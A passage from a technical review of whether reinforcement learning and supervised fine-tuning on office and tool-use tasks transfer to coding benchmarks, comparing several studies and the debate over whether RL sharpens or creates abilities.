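Persistence could account for some of the improvement. According to Surge AI, the original model and a version trained only with SFT often gathered the right evidence for an office task but stopped before writing the required file. The version also trained with RL finished the task. The company wrote that the reward did not explicitly encourage any of the changes it observed, but the effort floor that Mehta and colleagues later disclosed directly rewards ending normally. Mehta and colleagues accept that the floor may have caused some of the change in attempting and finishing tasks. Toolathlon's office category is a likely example, since the score there rose from zero to 16.5%.

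They reply that the reward contained nothing about careful goals or running tests, and that these changes appeared in code as well as office work. The count of read-only commands supports them a little, because the trained model used slightly fewer of these on coding tasks and so wasn't simply doing more of everything. Neither paper reports the most useful figure, which would be the share of coding attempts in which each model submitted any patch.

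It is also unclear which stage of training produced the coding gain. Surge AI trained SFT-only and RL-only versions and tested them on the holdout and three tool-use benchmarks, but its post describes no coding tests of these versions. The post promised a technical paper with detailed ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributed, but neither August paper reports the two versions' scores.

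The SFT stage matters because the teacher is much better at coding than the student. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* model card reports that the teacher scores 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro and 66.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with the student's 20.5% and 44.9%. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the teacher produced trajectories only for office tasks, so the student never saw its solutions to coding problems. But the student could still have picked up the teacher's working habits from the office examples. If that explains the gain, a developer would need to consider the source of the training examples as well as their subject.

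The training was also closer to programming than the company's summary suggests. Surge AI states in its post on the coding result that none of the tasks involved coding. Ritchie and colleagues don't list terminals among the things the collection covers, but Mehta and colleagues list both terminals and bash. They also explain that when a tool returned too much text, the system saved it to a file that the agent could search with grep, a text-finding command that coding agents also use. In its first post, the company describes the untrained model writing short scripts to process office files.

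Scores rose less on Terminal-Bench 2 than on SWE-Bench Pro, even though Terminal-Bench 2 consists entirely of command-line work. This suggests that practice with these tools was not the main cause of the coding gain. However, a change of two or three tasks is too small to rule it out, and the team did not train a version without the terminal tasks.

The office-work experiment also lacks a comparison with training on coding data. In an October paper from the same company, Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code with RL on 1,700 coding tasks, and its SWE-Bench Pro score rose from 60.1% to 64.8%, a gain of about 35 tasks. The office run gained 42 tasks from about a fifth as many training tasks. But the two runs started from different models, and Kimi K2.7 Code had already solved most of the benchmark, so the remaining tasks were probably harder. The coding run also had no SFT stage. On Terminal-Bench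 2.1, it gained about 13 tasks, several times the office run's gain on version 2. These results can't show whether office tasks are an efficient way to improve coding, and Ritchie and colleagues do not claim that they are.

All the August results come from one training run, as both papers acknowledge. The confidence interval above accounts for the choice of benchmark tasks but not for chance differences between training runs. In the Greek-language experiment, variation between seeds was larger than the whole coding gain here. It was much smaller in some other experiments, but nobody has measured it for this recipe. All five outside benchmarks improved, which is reassuring, but they test overlapping skills and the scores came from the same trained model, so one lucky run could have raised them all.

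Every author of both papers works for a company with a commercial interest in the result. Surge AI sells data, and it ends its post by arguing that great data can teach general capabilities. The team took some sensible precautions: it used outside benchmarks and did not let their scores influence the reward, the training settings or the choice of the final model. Mehta and colleagues also disclosed details that weaken their case, including the effort floor and the overlap with Toolathlon. But they refer to "five reported external evaluations" without saying whether there were others. In the October paper, the team states that the six benchmarks it reports are the only ones it ran.

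*sudo L7* (2026), a later paper on coding agents, cites the work of Ritchie and colleagues, but no other group seems to have repeated the office training so far, whether with a new seed, a different teacher or the terminal tasks removed.

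## Other tests of transfer, and where it fails

Comparing other pairs of training tasks and tests is the best way to judge whether the office run's coding gain is unusual. Researchers have trained models on customer service, mathematics, software engineering and puzzles derived from code, then tested them on other tasks. Most of these runs improved some abilities outside the training tasks. But the test tasks were usually closer to the training tasks than repository repairs are to office work, and in several experiments other skills got worse.

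### From customer service to other tool use

The experiment most like the office run comes from the same company. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion weights, as a support agent for a fictional PC parts shop called Corecraft. The shop has more than 2,500 records, such as orders, warranties and support tickets, which the agent reaches through 23 tools. In one task, the agent has to look up an order, notice that the motherboard doesn't fit the case, recommend a different case and recalculate the price. A language model graded each final answer against expert-written criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria met.

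After one pass of training on 1,000 tasks, the model's pass rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Its scores on outside benchmarks also rose, from 68.7% to 76.1% on the retail part of τ²-Bench and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon. On two sets of function calls from BFCL, where the original model already scored about 91%, the trained model scored 2.0 and 4.5 points higher.

The τ²-Bench result shows transfer between similar tasks, since both the training and the test involve helping a shop's customers. Toolathlon's tasks are much less like the training, and include grading coursework and managing Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. The 6.8-point gain there is also clearer evidence of transfer than the office run's 9.6 points, because Mehta and colleagues describe no overlap between Corecraft and the benchmark's code. They used RL alone, so the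 model can't have picked up a teacher model's habits, and the reward gave no minimum score for effort.

Each model attempted Toolathlon's 108 tasks three times. The number of tasks passed all three times rose from 10 to 19, while the number passed at least once rose from 32 to 38. Much of the gain was therefore in reliability. The repeats all used the same trained model, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

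There was no coding benchmark. The closest is a group of nine Toolathlon tasks that involve the version-control program Git and running servers. The trained model averaged 25.9% on them, but we can't tell whether that is a gain without the original model's score on the same tasks.

Mehta and colleagues credit the transfer to varied tasks, expert-written grading and realistic workflows. These explanations are reasonable, but the team didn't test them by training a model on a simpler shop, on synthetic tasks or with cruder grading, and it lists such comparisons as future work. The experiment is therefore evidence that transfer happened, but it provides little evidence about which features of the training caused it.

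### From coding problems to customer service and household tasks

Du, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, started from code and tested tool use. CodeGym turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves by calling tools, without writing any code. One problem is to find the number in a sorted list that is closest to a target. In the CodeGym version, the agent can't see the list, but it can ask for the list's length and the target, look up one position at a time, and submit an answer. An efficient agent starts near the middle and narrows the search, as a good program would. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

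The team built about 13,000 environments in this way, with tasks that need 44 tool calls on average. They trained five models and tested them on six benchmarks covering customer service, household tasks in a text-based world, logic puzzles and general knowledge.

| Model | Average before | Average after | Change (points) | Largest fall on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 27.0% | +2.8 | MMLU-Pro (knowledge), −0.3 |
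| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.9% | 40.5% | +4.6 | τ²-Bench, −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.3% | 49.6% | +7.3 | None |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.2% | 50.3% | +4.1 | None |
| QwQ-32B | 54.2% | 56.6% | +2.4 | ZebraLogic (puzzles), −3.3 |

The 32-billion-parameter model's best results were rises from 41.4% to 54.4% on the retail part of τ-Bench, an earlier version of τ²-Bench, and from 66.8% to 80.8% on the household tasks. The household gain is less impressive than it looks because it amounts to only seven tasks out of 50. QwQ-32B, which had already been trained heavily in reasoning, became worse at logic puzzles as it became better at using tools.

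Du and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more, but their 72-billion-parameter model gained less than the 14-billion and 32-billion ones. They trained it for half as many steps and trained each of the larger models only once, so the results don't establish how transfer depends on size.

The training and the tests cover very different subjects, since knowing how to search a sorted list doesn't help an agent handle an airline booking. But both require the agent to work through a procedure with tools, reading each result before deciding what to do next, and this skill is probably what transferred. The team didn't test whether the trained models also became better at writing programs, which would be useful to know.

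One of their comparisons tested which training tasks are more useful. They filtered the collection to keep tasks that needed between 10 and 256 tool calls, offered at least four tools, and were passed by the untrained 32-billion-parameter model at most one time in four. Training on the filtered collection raised the average to 49.6%, compared with 46.2% for the unfiltered one. The comparison varied the training data directly, but the filter changed length, variety and difficulty together, so the 3.4-point difference can't be attributed to any one of them.

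The number of tool calls per attempt also rose during training. This is only a correlation, because the team did not vary the length of attempts independently. The smallest model made the most calls, largely by repeating failed calls with the same arguments, so longer attempts do not always mean better work.

### From mathematics with a code interpreter to other subjects

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, gave a model a Python interpreter, trained it with RL only on mathematics problems, and tested it on other subjects. A chemistry question about gas pressures, for example, becomes much easier if the model can write a few lines of code to solve the equation. The training rewarded correct answers and tool calls in a valid format.

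Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.7% across three benchmarks of science and general questions without the interpreter, and 38.7% with it. After training, it averaged 53.2%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the three averages were 51.8%, 46.6% and 62.0%.

The interpreter lowered the untrained models' scores in mathematics as well as in unfamiliar subjects. On one mathematics benchmark, the smaller model's score fell from 51.9% to 18.0%. The size of the transfer therefore depends on the baseline. The smaller model gained 14.5 points when it had the interpreter both before and after training, but some of that gain was recovery from its initial trouble with the tool. It gained 8.5 points over the original model's best score, which is the more relevant figure for setting a ceiling.

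Without the two-part reward, the smaller model still improved at competition mathematics, from 3.2% to 37.5% on AIME 2024. But on WebInstruct, a set of questions from many subjects, it scored 60.2%, about the same as the original model without the interpreter (60.4%). The larger model showed the same pattern, scoring 68.9% on WebInstruct compared with 68.5% for the original. A large gain on the training subject can therefore come with no improvement over the original model elsewhere.

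Chen and colleagues argue that the model learned how to use tools, rather than learning facts about mathematics, and that this skill carried over. Their main results don't test this by comparing their models with others trained by RL on the same mathematics without the interpreter. Huan and colleagues trained a model by RL on mathematics without tools, and its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 42.6% to 57.7%, a larger gain than either of Chen's models made. The base models differed, but the result suggests that mathematics training can help with science questions even without an interpreter.

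Some of the targets are also quite close to the training. One of the three benchmarks tests the use of theorems, and mathematics is one of WebInstruct's subjects. However, three earlier 7-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics with tools scored between 48.9% and 52.1% on the same average, so the result doesn't depend on one team's training method. Chen and colleagues did not run a coding benchmark, though their model wrote Python throughout its training.

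### From agentic coding to harder and longer coding

In the October paper on Kimi K2.7 Code, Mehta and colleagues trained and tested only on software tasks. They used 1,000 tasks that change a real repository and 700 command-line tasks. For the repository tasks, one set of tests checked the requested change and another checked that existing features still worked. The reward was the share of the first set that passed, or zero if any existing feature broke.

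The trained model passed more tasks on every benchmark the team ran. In the table, p is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect.

| Benchmark | How it differs from the training | Original passes | Trained passes | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Same format | 439 of 731 | 474 of 731 | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | Larger features | 35 of 113 | 49 of 113 | 0.055 |
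| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Same format, new harness | 60 of 89 | 73 of 89 | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1 of 74 | 8 of 66 | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Revision of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0 of 66 | 5 of 66 | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | Builds lasting hours, new harness | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.089 |

Half of these results are not significant at the 5% level on their own, but together they are convincing, with a pooled gain of 7.0 points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 11.0). The team collected its training tasks before DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and 4, and SWE-Marathon were released, so those benchmarks can't have influenced the choice of tasks. Two of the original model's scores come from public leaderboards, which makes the comparison less exact. On DeepSWE this probably understates the gain, since the team's own test of the original model gave only 30 passes.

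The original model passed none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4. Training on other command-line tasks raised that to five, so its score before training was not a ceiling on its score afterwards.

The failures help explain such jumps. On DeepSWE, the original model's median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested change. In one task, the model built almost the whole feature but defined two functions outside the object where the specification required them. It failed the task despite passing 121 of 137 tests. When a model is this close on many tasks, a little more care can raise the pass rate a lot.

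The trained model also took fewer steps, with the median attempt falling from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. In the Corecraft run, however, the average number of turns on Toolathlon rose from 27.9 to 33.2. So transfer can come with either shorter or longer attempts, and working for longer can't explain the gains in coding.

All of this transfer is between similar tasks. The subject matter is the same, the command line is the main tool throughout, and four of the six benchmarks used a harness much like the one in training. The team tested nothing outside coding, so it is unknown whether these 1,700 tasks would also have improved work with spreadsheets and documents, which would be the reverse of the transfer the office run found.

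### Three training domains without a test between them

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Universe RL*, came close to an ideal transfer experiment. They built software for training agents through the Model Context Protocol and used it to train gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, separately in three domains. The success rate rose from about 11% to 43% on bug fixing, from 22% to 52% on web research, and from 48% to 55% on everyday applications such as shopping and banking.

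These are success rates during training, on the tasks the models were practising. They are good evidence that the same software and settings can train agents for very different work, but not evidence of transfer, because the team reports no test of any model outside its own domain. The rates also peaked near 60%, 65% and 70%, well above their final values, so the final figures alone may poorly summarise even learning within a domain.

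The web-research run is particularly relevant to office work because its questions require evidence from many pages. The untrained model tended to answer quickly, but over training its responses grew from under 3,000 tokens to around 40,000. Testing the trained model on the bug-fixing tasks would have shown whether practice in combining many documents improves coding. Since the models and environments already exist, testing all nine combinations of model and environment would cost far less than new training runs.

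### Gains that stayed within the domain

Results from published models are less encouraging than these experiments. Hu and colleagues used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 open-weight models trained by RL with the models they started from. On average, scores rose by 2.87 points on the subjects in each model's training and fell by 3.19 points on other subjects.

One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30.12 points on its training subject and lost 23.31 elsewhere. If each of the 18 models counts equally, this one accounts for more than half of the average gain and about two fifths of the average loss. The typical model therefore probably gained and lost less than average.

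The variation between models may matter more than the average. DeepScaleR and STILL-3 started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, and their developers trained both on mathematics. DeepScaleR gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 in other subjects, while STILL-3 improved in mathematics but became significantly worse in other subjects. The starting model and training subject were therefore not enough to predict even the direction of transfer.

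These comparisons can't show which part of each recipe mattered. The team's controlled experiment avoids that problem. In it, training on mathematics or code did not help with legal and financial questions, but training on knowledge-heavy subjects improved performance on mathematics and code. The pattern was similar with another RL algorithm, a second pass through the data and a different starting model.

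That asymmetry fits the office result, in which training on loosely structured work improved performance on highly structured work. The support is weak, because Hu and colleagues used small models and single-answer questions, with no files to search or tools to operate. Their explanation, that transfer depends on a similar form of reasoning, also does not easily account for the asymmetry, because two subjects are equally similar whichever one is used for training.

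### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Several teams report that RL transfers better than SFT. Huan and colleagues first saw this in more than 20 published models. Those trained by RL usually kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained by SFT often lost some. The models also differed in many other ways, so the team's controlled comparison on copies of Qwen3-14B-Base is stronger evidence. Two of the copies were trained by SFT, one on the teacher's solutions with long reasoning and the other on its solutions without it.

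| Test | Base | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, no long reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four benchmarks | 27.7% | 49.8% | 32.3% | 53.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 23.5% | 40.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (detecting false statements) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 40.7% |

The copy trained on long reasoning learned almost as much mathematics as the RL copy, so its 7.8-point loss in coding doesn't mean the training failed. A developer who tested only mathematics would have seen two successful runs and missed their gap of nearly 19 points in coding.

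Some of the apparent losses may be failures to answer in the right form. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score far above 2.3%. The SFT models more likely gave answers that the grader couldn't read, which fits their sharp fall in following instructions. If so, they may still have had some of the ability the test was meant to measure. Such losses can be reversible, and developers should be slow to treat them as proof that an ability is gone.

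Huan and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model's internal activity. They reduced that activity to its two main directions and measured the shift between the base model and each trained copy. On mathematics, the average shift was 8.5 for RL and 19.2 for SFT with long reasoning. But on the tests that need little reasoning, the shifts were almost the same, at 36.9 for RL and 38.2 for SFT, even though the RL copy averaged 53.2% on those tests and the SFT copy 21.1%, so the size of the shift can't be the whole explanation. Their other measure, how much training changed the next-token probabilities, separated the two methods more clearly.

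The CodeGym experiments complicate the claim that RL transfers better. Du and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model in four ways and compared each version's success on new CodeGym tasks with its average on the six outside benchmarks.

| Training | New CodeGym tasks | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| SFT on solutions from a program | 65.6% | 41.3% |
| SFT on a stronger model's trajectories | 75.0% | 47.9% |
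| RL on unfiltered tasks | 75.0% | 46.2% |
| RL on filtered tasks | 81.0% | 49.6% |

Only one of Du and colleagues' two SFT models fits their statement that SFT led to marked degradation outside CodeGym. The model that imitated a program became much better at CodeGym and slightly worse elsewhere, including a fall of 11.3 points in retail customer service. The one that imitated a stronger model gained 5.6 points outside CodeGym, about three quarters of the best RL model's gain. This gain was less even, since more than half of it came from an 18-point rise on the airline part of τ-Bench.

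Of the two models that scored 75.0% on new CodeGym tasks, the SFT model did slightly better than the RL model on other kinds of tasks. The SFT models trained once on each of 10,000 trajectories, while the RL models made about 410,000 attempts over 100 steps, so some of RL's advantage may come from the extra training.

The kind of example a model imitates seems to matter as much as whether it learns by imitation. A program's solution is a list of correct tool calls, while a stronger model's trajectory can also include its reasoning about what to do next, and that reasoning may be what transfers. But Huan's SFT copies lost coding ability even though they imitated a strong model. They were trained on solutions to mathematics problems, with no tools to call and no results to react to, which may explain the different outcome. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

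The office run combined both methods. Huan's results make RL the more likely source of its coding gain, but given the CodeGym results, the teacher's trajectories are still a plausible source.

### Strength of the evidence

In the table, "outside" means outside the training subject, and changes are in percentage points. The controls are strongest where a team trained copies of one model that differed in only one respect.

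| Study | Source | Target | Change | Quality of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues, Corecraft | Customer service | Toolathlon | +6.8 | Weak: one training run, no comparison training |
| Du and colleagues | Tool tasks made from coding problems | Six benchmarks of tool use and reasoning | +2.4 to +7.3 | Moderate: five models, SFT and filter comparisons, unequal amounts of training |
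| Chen and colleagues | Mathematics with an interpreter | Science and general questions | +8.5 and +10.2 over the original without the tool | Moderate: parts of the method removed in turn, but no RL without the tool |
| Mehta and colleagues, coding | Repository and command-line tasks | Other coding benchmarks | +7.0 pooled | Moderate: new benchmarks and significance tests, but one training run |
| Luo and colleagues | Bug fixing, web research, everyday applications | None | Not measured | None for transfer |
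| Hu and colleagues, published models | Mostly mathematics and code | Outside subjects | −3.19 | Weak: recipes differ between models |
| Hu and colleagues, own training | Mathematics or code | Legal and financial questions | No reliable gain | Strong: same model, settings and number of problems |
| Huan and colleagues, SFT | Mathematics | LiveCodeBench | −7.8 and −6.2 | Strong: same model and questions as the RL copy |
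| Huan and colleagues, RL | Mathematics | LiveCodeBench | +10.9 | Strong: same model and questions as the SFT copies |

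## Whether further training draws out an ability or creates one

The office run raised the share of coding tasks the model could solve in one attempt. This increase could mean either that the model learned something new or that it became more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. By giving the model many attempts at a task before training, a developer can reveal an ability that it shows rarely, but not one that it doesn't yet have.

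### Three ways a score can rise

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) asks how often a model produces a complete correct solution before RL begins, and whether it can already carry out each skill in the solution separately. The answers distinguish three cases.

In the simplest case, the model already solves the task occasionally, and training makes that solution more likely. Researchers call this sharpening. Suppose a model succeeds on 2% of attempts (its pass@1). Its pass@256 is already above 99%, so if RL raises pass@1 to 60%, pass@256 hardly changes.

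A model may instead have all the skills but almost never combine them. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, its pass@256 is about 0.03%. If training then teaches it to combine the skills, raising its success rate to 30%, its pass@256 rises to almost 100%.

Finally, if the model lacks one of the skills, RL has no successful attempts to reward. Neither score is likely to change until the model learns that skill another way, such as from a teacher's solutions or more pretraining.

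| What training does | pass@1 | pass@k at large k |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an existing solution more likely | Rises | Changes little, or falls |
| Combines known skills | Rises | Rises from near zero |
| Supplies a missing skill | Rises | Rises from near zero |

Composition and acquisition have the same effect on these scores, so telling them apart requires testing the individual skills separately. Qu treats the cases as regions of a continuum. A solution that appears once in five attempts and one that appears once in 100,000 are both available for training to sharpen, but RL with eight attempts per task will rarely sample the second.

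### The argument that RL only sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 base models of three sizes and Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained with RL on mathematics problems. Each pair had the same prompt, without worked examples, and the same sampling settings. They plotted pass@k for k into the hundreds, and up to 1,024 in some tests.

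With one attempt (k = 1), the RL-trained models score higher, but the base models improve faster with more attempts and overtake them somewhere in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led its RL-trained counterpart by about 9 points at k = 128. Another RL-trained model led its base model by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but still fell behind at higher k. Coding and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

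Yue and colleagues also followed a training run of their own, in which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined. A likely reason is that RL shifts probability towards approaches that often earn a reward and away from unusual ones that solve a few hard problems. Consistent with this, more problems had a success rate near 100% after RL, but more also had a success rate of zero. Sampling the trained model with more randomness did not close the gap in pass@256.

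Their claim that the base model already contains the trained model's solutions rests partly on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. The RL-trained model's answers had no higher perplexity under the base model than the base model's own more typical answers. But the team tested only two competition problems, and an average can hide a crucial token that the base model would rarely produce. In a 1,000-token answer, a token with a probability of one in 10,000 adds less than 1% to the perplexity.

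*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a newer result that looks similar. RL on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and the paper concludes without qualification that RL does not expand what a model can do. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30. If the benchmark had 30 problems, as a year's AIME competition does, the decline is one problem.

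Even if the argument is right about RL, it doesn't cover imitation of a stronger model. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight model that had trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's throughout. The office run's SFT stage could therefore have added new abilities even if its RL stage only sharpened existing ones. Yue and colleagues also limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that RL in which an agent interacts with an environment over many turns might take a model beyond its base abilities. The office run used this kind of RL.

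### Answers that a model can guess

Pass@k counts an attempt as a success if the final answer is right, regardless of the reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program picking numbers at random would find the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. A base model that matches the further-trained model at large k may therefore be guessing.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, repeated the comparison but counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model checked each solution several times. When only answers were checked, the base model caught up with the RL-trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning was checked too, the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024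 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, where the base model could solve most problems with correct reasoning, and the RL-trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

The checker is itself a fallible model and might be biased towards the tidier reasoning that RL tends to produce. To guard against errors, Wen and colleagues read cases in which the base model got the right answer but failed the check. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions by hand, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems that the base model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. For AIME 2024 the count was 5 of 6, a sample too small to rule out much guessing. The widest gap in the newer experiment was on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended. Partly memorised solutions may therefore have helped the base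 model on the older tests.

Code is harder to guess, since a program has to pass its unit tests, and here the two teams got different results. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models caught up with the RL-trained ones on LiveCodeBench. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the model its developers had started from, and found that RL raised pass@k on most versions of the same benchmark, even at large k. A second RL-trained model also stayed ahead of that starting model, though at large k only on the medium and hard problems. The teams tested different models, so the training recipe probably explains the disagreement. A ceiling on what training can produce has to allow for the recipes that expand what a model can do, even if most recipes don't.

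The length and variety of training may partly explain the difference. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project, is the best-known attempt to test this. According to Wen and colleagues, its developers saw new reasoning patterns after RL, though they acknowledged some loss in pass@k. They suspected that earlier experiments had trained on only one domain and stopped before the model had begun to explore.

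### Learning to combine skills

Experiments with invented tasks avoid much of this dispute because the researchers know exactly what the model learned before RL. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that change a string, such as by reordering or filtering its characters, and gave them meaningless names like func_16. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B what each function does. They then hid the definitions and trained the model by RL to predict the output of two functions applied in turn, such as func_16(func_15(x)). They tested it on chains of up to six functions, none of which had appeared in the RL stage.

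Training on single functions didn't teach the model to chain them. A copy trained by RL on single functions reached about 90% accuracy on those but stayed below 25% on pairs, where it should have scored about 81% if chaining were no harder than doing the two steps separately. It scored close to zero on longer chains. Training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, although the model hadn't trained on either length. Pass@k also rose substantially on chains where the starting model's pass@k had been near zero.

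The training method also mattered. The RL copy scored 64% on new pairs and 27% on chains of three. Another copy, trained on the same pairs by imitating correct solutions, scored 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on chains of three.

Yuan and colleagues then tested transfer to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. RL on string functions alone raised accuracy on harder Countdown problems to 35%, provided the model had already learned the puzzle's basic operations. This may be the closest laboratory parallel to the office result, though it is a loose one, since string puzzles are far simpler than repairing code repositories. Qwen3.5 could already write code and solved a fifth of SWE-Bench Pro before the office training, so that training could have helped it on the benchmark by giving it practice at linking many steps, without teaching it anything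 about software.

Other teams have found composition harder to teach. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the models still failed almost all problems that needed two skills together. Yuan and colleagues think this happened because the training never rewarded combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. This evidence suggests that training on long office tasks is more likely to produce far transfer than drills on single tool calls.

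*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter condition, using problems that chain together several pieces of algebra. RL extended the model's ability to chains of three to five pieces only if earlier SFT had included some two-piece examples. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do every piece. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

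The conflict may depend on whether the model ever succeeds during training. If it solves a problem on 5% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success about a third of the time. At 0.01%, that happens in fewer than one group in a thousand, and RL has almost nothing to reinforce. Yuan's model must have solved some pairs by itself, because a reward for correct answers alone could not otherwise have taught it anything. Qu's experiments with three small models support this explanation. Models that performed every skill reliably still failed to improve if they never produced a complete solution during RL, and a modest number of worked combinations was enough to start learning.

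Two more papers show how much a model can improve from a starting score of zero. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the pretrained model solved none of the hardest problems in an artificial grammar in 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it solved some of them within 16 attempts. The model had seen the component procedures in pretraining, and RL organised them into longer ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a teacher's guidance on a few problems just beyond the model's reach, so that some attempts succeeded and RL could continue from there. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RL did.

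### New results with agents and search tools

RL might be more productive for agents than it is on self-contained mathematics problems, because an agent can use what it finds in one step to choose the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this with a search tool in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*. Some questions need two separate searches, while others need a search whose terms depend on an earlier result, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The team trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by RL and another by SFT on the same 200 questions, then gave each model 64 attempts at 100 new questions of each kind. Mathematics problems, which were not in the training, served as a control.

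| Questions solved at least once in 64 attempts | Original | SFT | RL | Gained and lost after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

On the dependent searches, where one search must build on another, the original model did slightly better on a single attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but the RL model pulled ahead with more attempts. Sharpening would produce the opposite pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL gave the agent abilities, specifically on these questions, that the original lacked however many attempts it was given.

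The counts are too small to support that conclusion. A split at least as uneven as five to one would arise by chance about 22% of the time. Combining both kinds of search question gives ten gained and two lost, a split with a probability of about 4%, which is some evidence of a real expansion. But the gain was identical on separate and dependent searches, which weakens the claim that it is specific to dependent ones. The three mathematics problems "gained" with no change in the total also show how easily a problem can move between no successes and one. The evidence for a difference between RL and SFT on dependent searches is stronger, since RL solved nine questions that SFT did not, and SFT solved one that RL did not.

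*KARL* (2026), a report on agents that search for information, cites a different pattern as evidence that training creates new abilities. After three rounds of RL, the trained model did as well in one attempt as the original did in eight, and better in two than the original did in sixteen. Sharpening existing abilities could produce this pattern on its own. If every task had a 5% chance of success per attempt before training and 35% after, the original would pass 34% of tasks in eight attempts and 56% in sixteen, while the trained model would pass 35% in one and 58% in two. Sixteen attempts are therefore too few to tell whether training created new abilities or sharpened existing ones.

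The training objective may matter too. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own method, MaxRL, with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each attempt against others in its group. The model trained with MaxRL solved every AIME 2025 problem that the original and GRPO-trained models solved, plus three more. Three problems are weak evidence, but the paper also reports that MaxRL models had higher pass@k than the base model in most of its tests. A developer who had seen GRPO sharpen a model could not assume that a different objective would do the same.

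### Small gains in reliability over long tasks

Far transfer can occur without a new ability, because small gains in reliability compound over a long task. If a task has 40 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of completing the task is q⁴⁰.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 40 steps |
|---|---|
| 97% | 30% |
| 98% | 45% |
| 99% | 67% |

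Each extra percentage point of per-step success adds 15 to 22 points to the completion rate. If training on office work makes a model slightly less likely to misread a file or forget a requirement, that improvement also applies to each step of a coding task. If SWE-Bench Pro tasks had 40 independent steps, a rise in per-step success from 96.1% to 96.7% would account for the office run's whole gain on the benchmark, from 20.5% to 26.3%. A change that small would be almost impossible to notice by reading individual steps.

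Real tasks break the independence assumption, because a model that has misunderstood a repository will make many related mistakes, while on a familiar one it may make none. Suppose the success rate per step is 99.9% on half the tasks and 94.1% on the other half. The average is still 97%, but the model completes 52% of tasks instead of 30%. Preventing a third of all errors raises the completion rate by about 6 points, compared with 15 when every task is equally hard. When errors are clustered, a general improvement in reliability therefore raises the completion rate less than the simple formula predicts.

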